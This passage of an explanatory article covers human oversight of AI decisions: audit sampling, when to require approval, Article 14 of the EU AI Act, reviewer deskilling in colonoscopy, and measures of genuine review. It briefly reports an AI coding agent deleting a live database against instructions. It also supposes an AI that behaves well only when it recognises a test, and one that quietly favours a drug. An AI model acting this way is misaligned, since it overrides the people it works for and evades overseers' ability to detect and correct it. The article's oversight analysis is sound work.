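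Moving reviewers to auditing saves more of their time, but audits can miss rare failures. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 cases has people check a random 5% of the AI's decisions. At the usual error rate of 4%, they would expect to find about 20 errors in 500 cases. If a new model doubled that rate, they would expect about 40 and have good reason to investigate. But if the AI fails severely twice a year, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of those failures. The organisation would have to send dangerous cases to people before the AI's decision takes effect, or check many more of them afterwards.

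Ghanem bases the choice on five properties of an action: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can undo the action, how quickly it has to happen, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence it. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important. An AI could block a suspicious internet address by itself if the block expires automatically, but a person should approve a change to the code that controls who can log in. These rules suit software better than medicine, where mistakes are often impossible to undo.

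### Should a person still approve each decision?

Accountability is one reason an organisation might keep human approval even when its reviewers make the results worse. Laws and professional rules generally hold a person or company responsible for harm, and people who expect to justify a decision may take more care over it. Ghanem cites an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an instruction to change nothing. The chief executive of the company that sold the agent had to answer for it in public.

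Values are another reason. Accurate predictions of who will miss a court date don't determine how many people a court should detain to prevent one missed date. Someone has to decide what the system should aim for, and its accuracy doesn't give its makers the right to decide. Patients may also object to fully automated care. Nina Kottler, a radiologist Orenstein interviewed, says they don't want it.

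The most serious concern is an AI that performs accurately in tests but pursues the wrong aim. It could behave well whenever it recognised a test and differently in real use. A high accuracy score would then be a poor reason to trust it, and people with the power to stop it might be the last protection.

None of these arguments clearly requires a person to approve every case. Ghanem concludes that people should set the system's requirements, answer for its results and be able to halt it, and that they can do this without approving individual actions. Requiring approval can even weaken accountability if an organisation blames a reviewer for a decision they had neither the time nor the ability to judge.

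Approving each decision is also a weak defence against an AI with the wrong aim if the harm appears only across many cases. Suppose an AI slightly favours one company's drug whenever two drugs would work equally well. A doctor would find nothing wrong with any single prescription, but an auditor comparing thousands could see the pattern. The case for keeping approval is strongest where one bad decision would be both recognisable and irreversible.

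### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. As Ghanem notes, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

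Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is using biometrics to identify people at a distance, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law also sets no test of whether overrides improve the results. An organisation could satisfy the wording by giving people a real power to intervene, even if they would do better to use it rarely.

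The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since moved to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

### When reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers' power to intervene is of little use if they can no longer do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths, but continued to do some examinations without it.

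The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

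The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the drop, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The extra work might have left doctors tired or hurried, causing them to miss more growths. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill in three months. They might instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which an organisation could probably correct more easily than a loss of ability.

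Even a modest loss of the reviewer's skill could bring the second crossover forward. In year two of the invented example, the reviewer is right 85% of the time and the AI 87%, and together they reach 89%. If the reviewer's accuracy fell to 80% and their habits stayed the same, the two together would be right about 86% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

An organisation can watch for loss of skill by testing reviewers without AI before it introduces the system and at regular intervals afterwards. Ghanem also recommends scheduling unaided practice. Both take time, so they make most sense where people must be able to take over from the AI. If nobody will ever need to do the task by hand, the loss of skill may be acceptable, as it was with many skills that earlier machines replaced.

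### Signs that a review is still real

An approval in the records doesn't show that anyone checked the work. The measures below follow Ghanem's conditions for effective oversight:

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Faults found without AI help | The rate falls from one test to the next |
| Time per case | Reviewers typically take less time than a competent check needs |
| Answers recorded before seeing the AI's | Few exist, or they almost never differ from the AI's |
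| Planted errors found | The rate falls as reviewers get used to the system |
| Overrides compared with the AI's known error rate | Reviewers almost never override an AI that makes mistakes |
| Time needed to stop the system in a drill | Harm would occur before anyone could stop it |

The override rate limits how many of the AI's errors reviewers can correct. If the AI makes 400 errors a year and reviewers override it 40 times, they correct at most a tenth of its errors. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because overrides can be wrong, so the organisation still has to check whether the reviewer or the AI was right.

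These measures work best together, because reviewers can satisfy one without reviewing well. They can leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it, or learn to recognise planted errors. Comprehension audits, which question people about finished work, would be harder to pass without understanding that work.

Ghanem argues that if reviewers lack the time or skill to check the work, the organisation shouldn't count them as oversight. It could give them fewer cases and more time, or move them to the cases where they still catch errors. Until it does, it should judge the system's safety as if nobody were checking.
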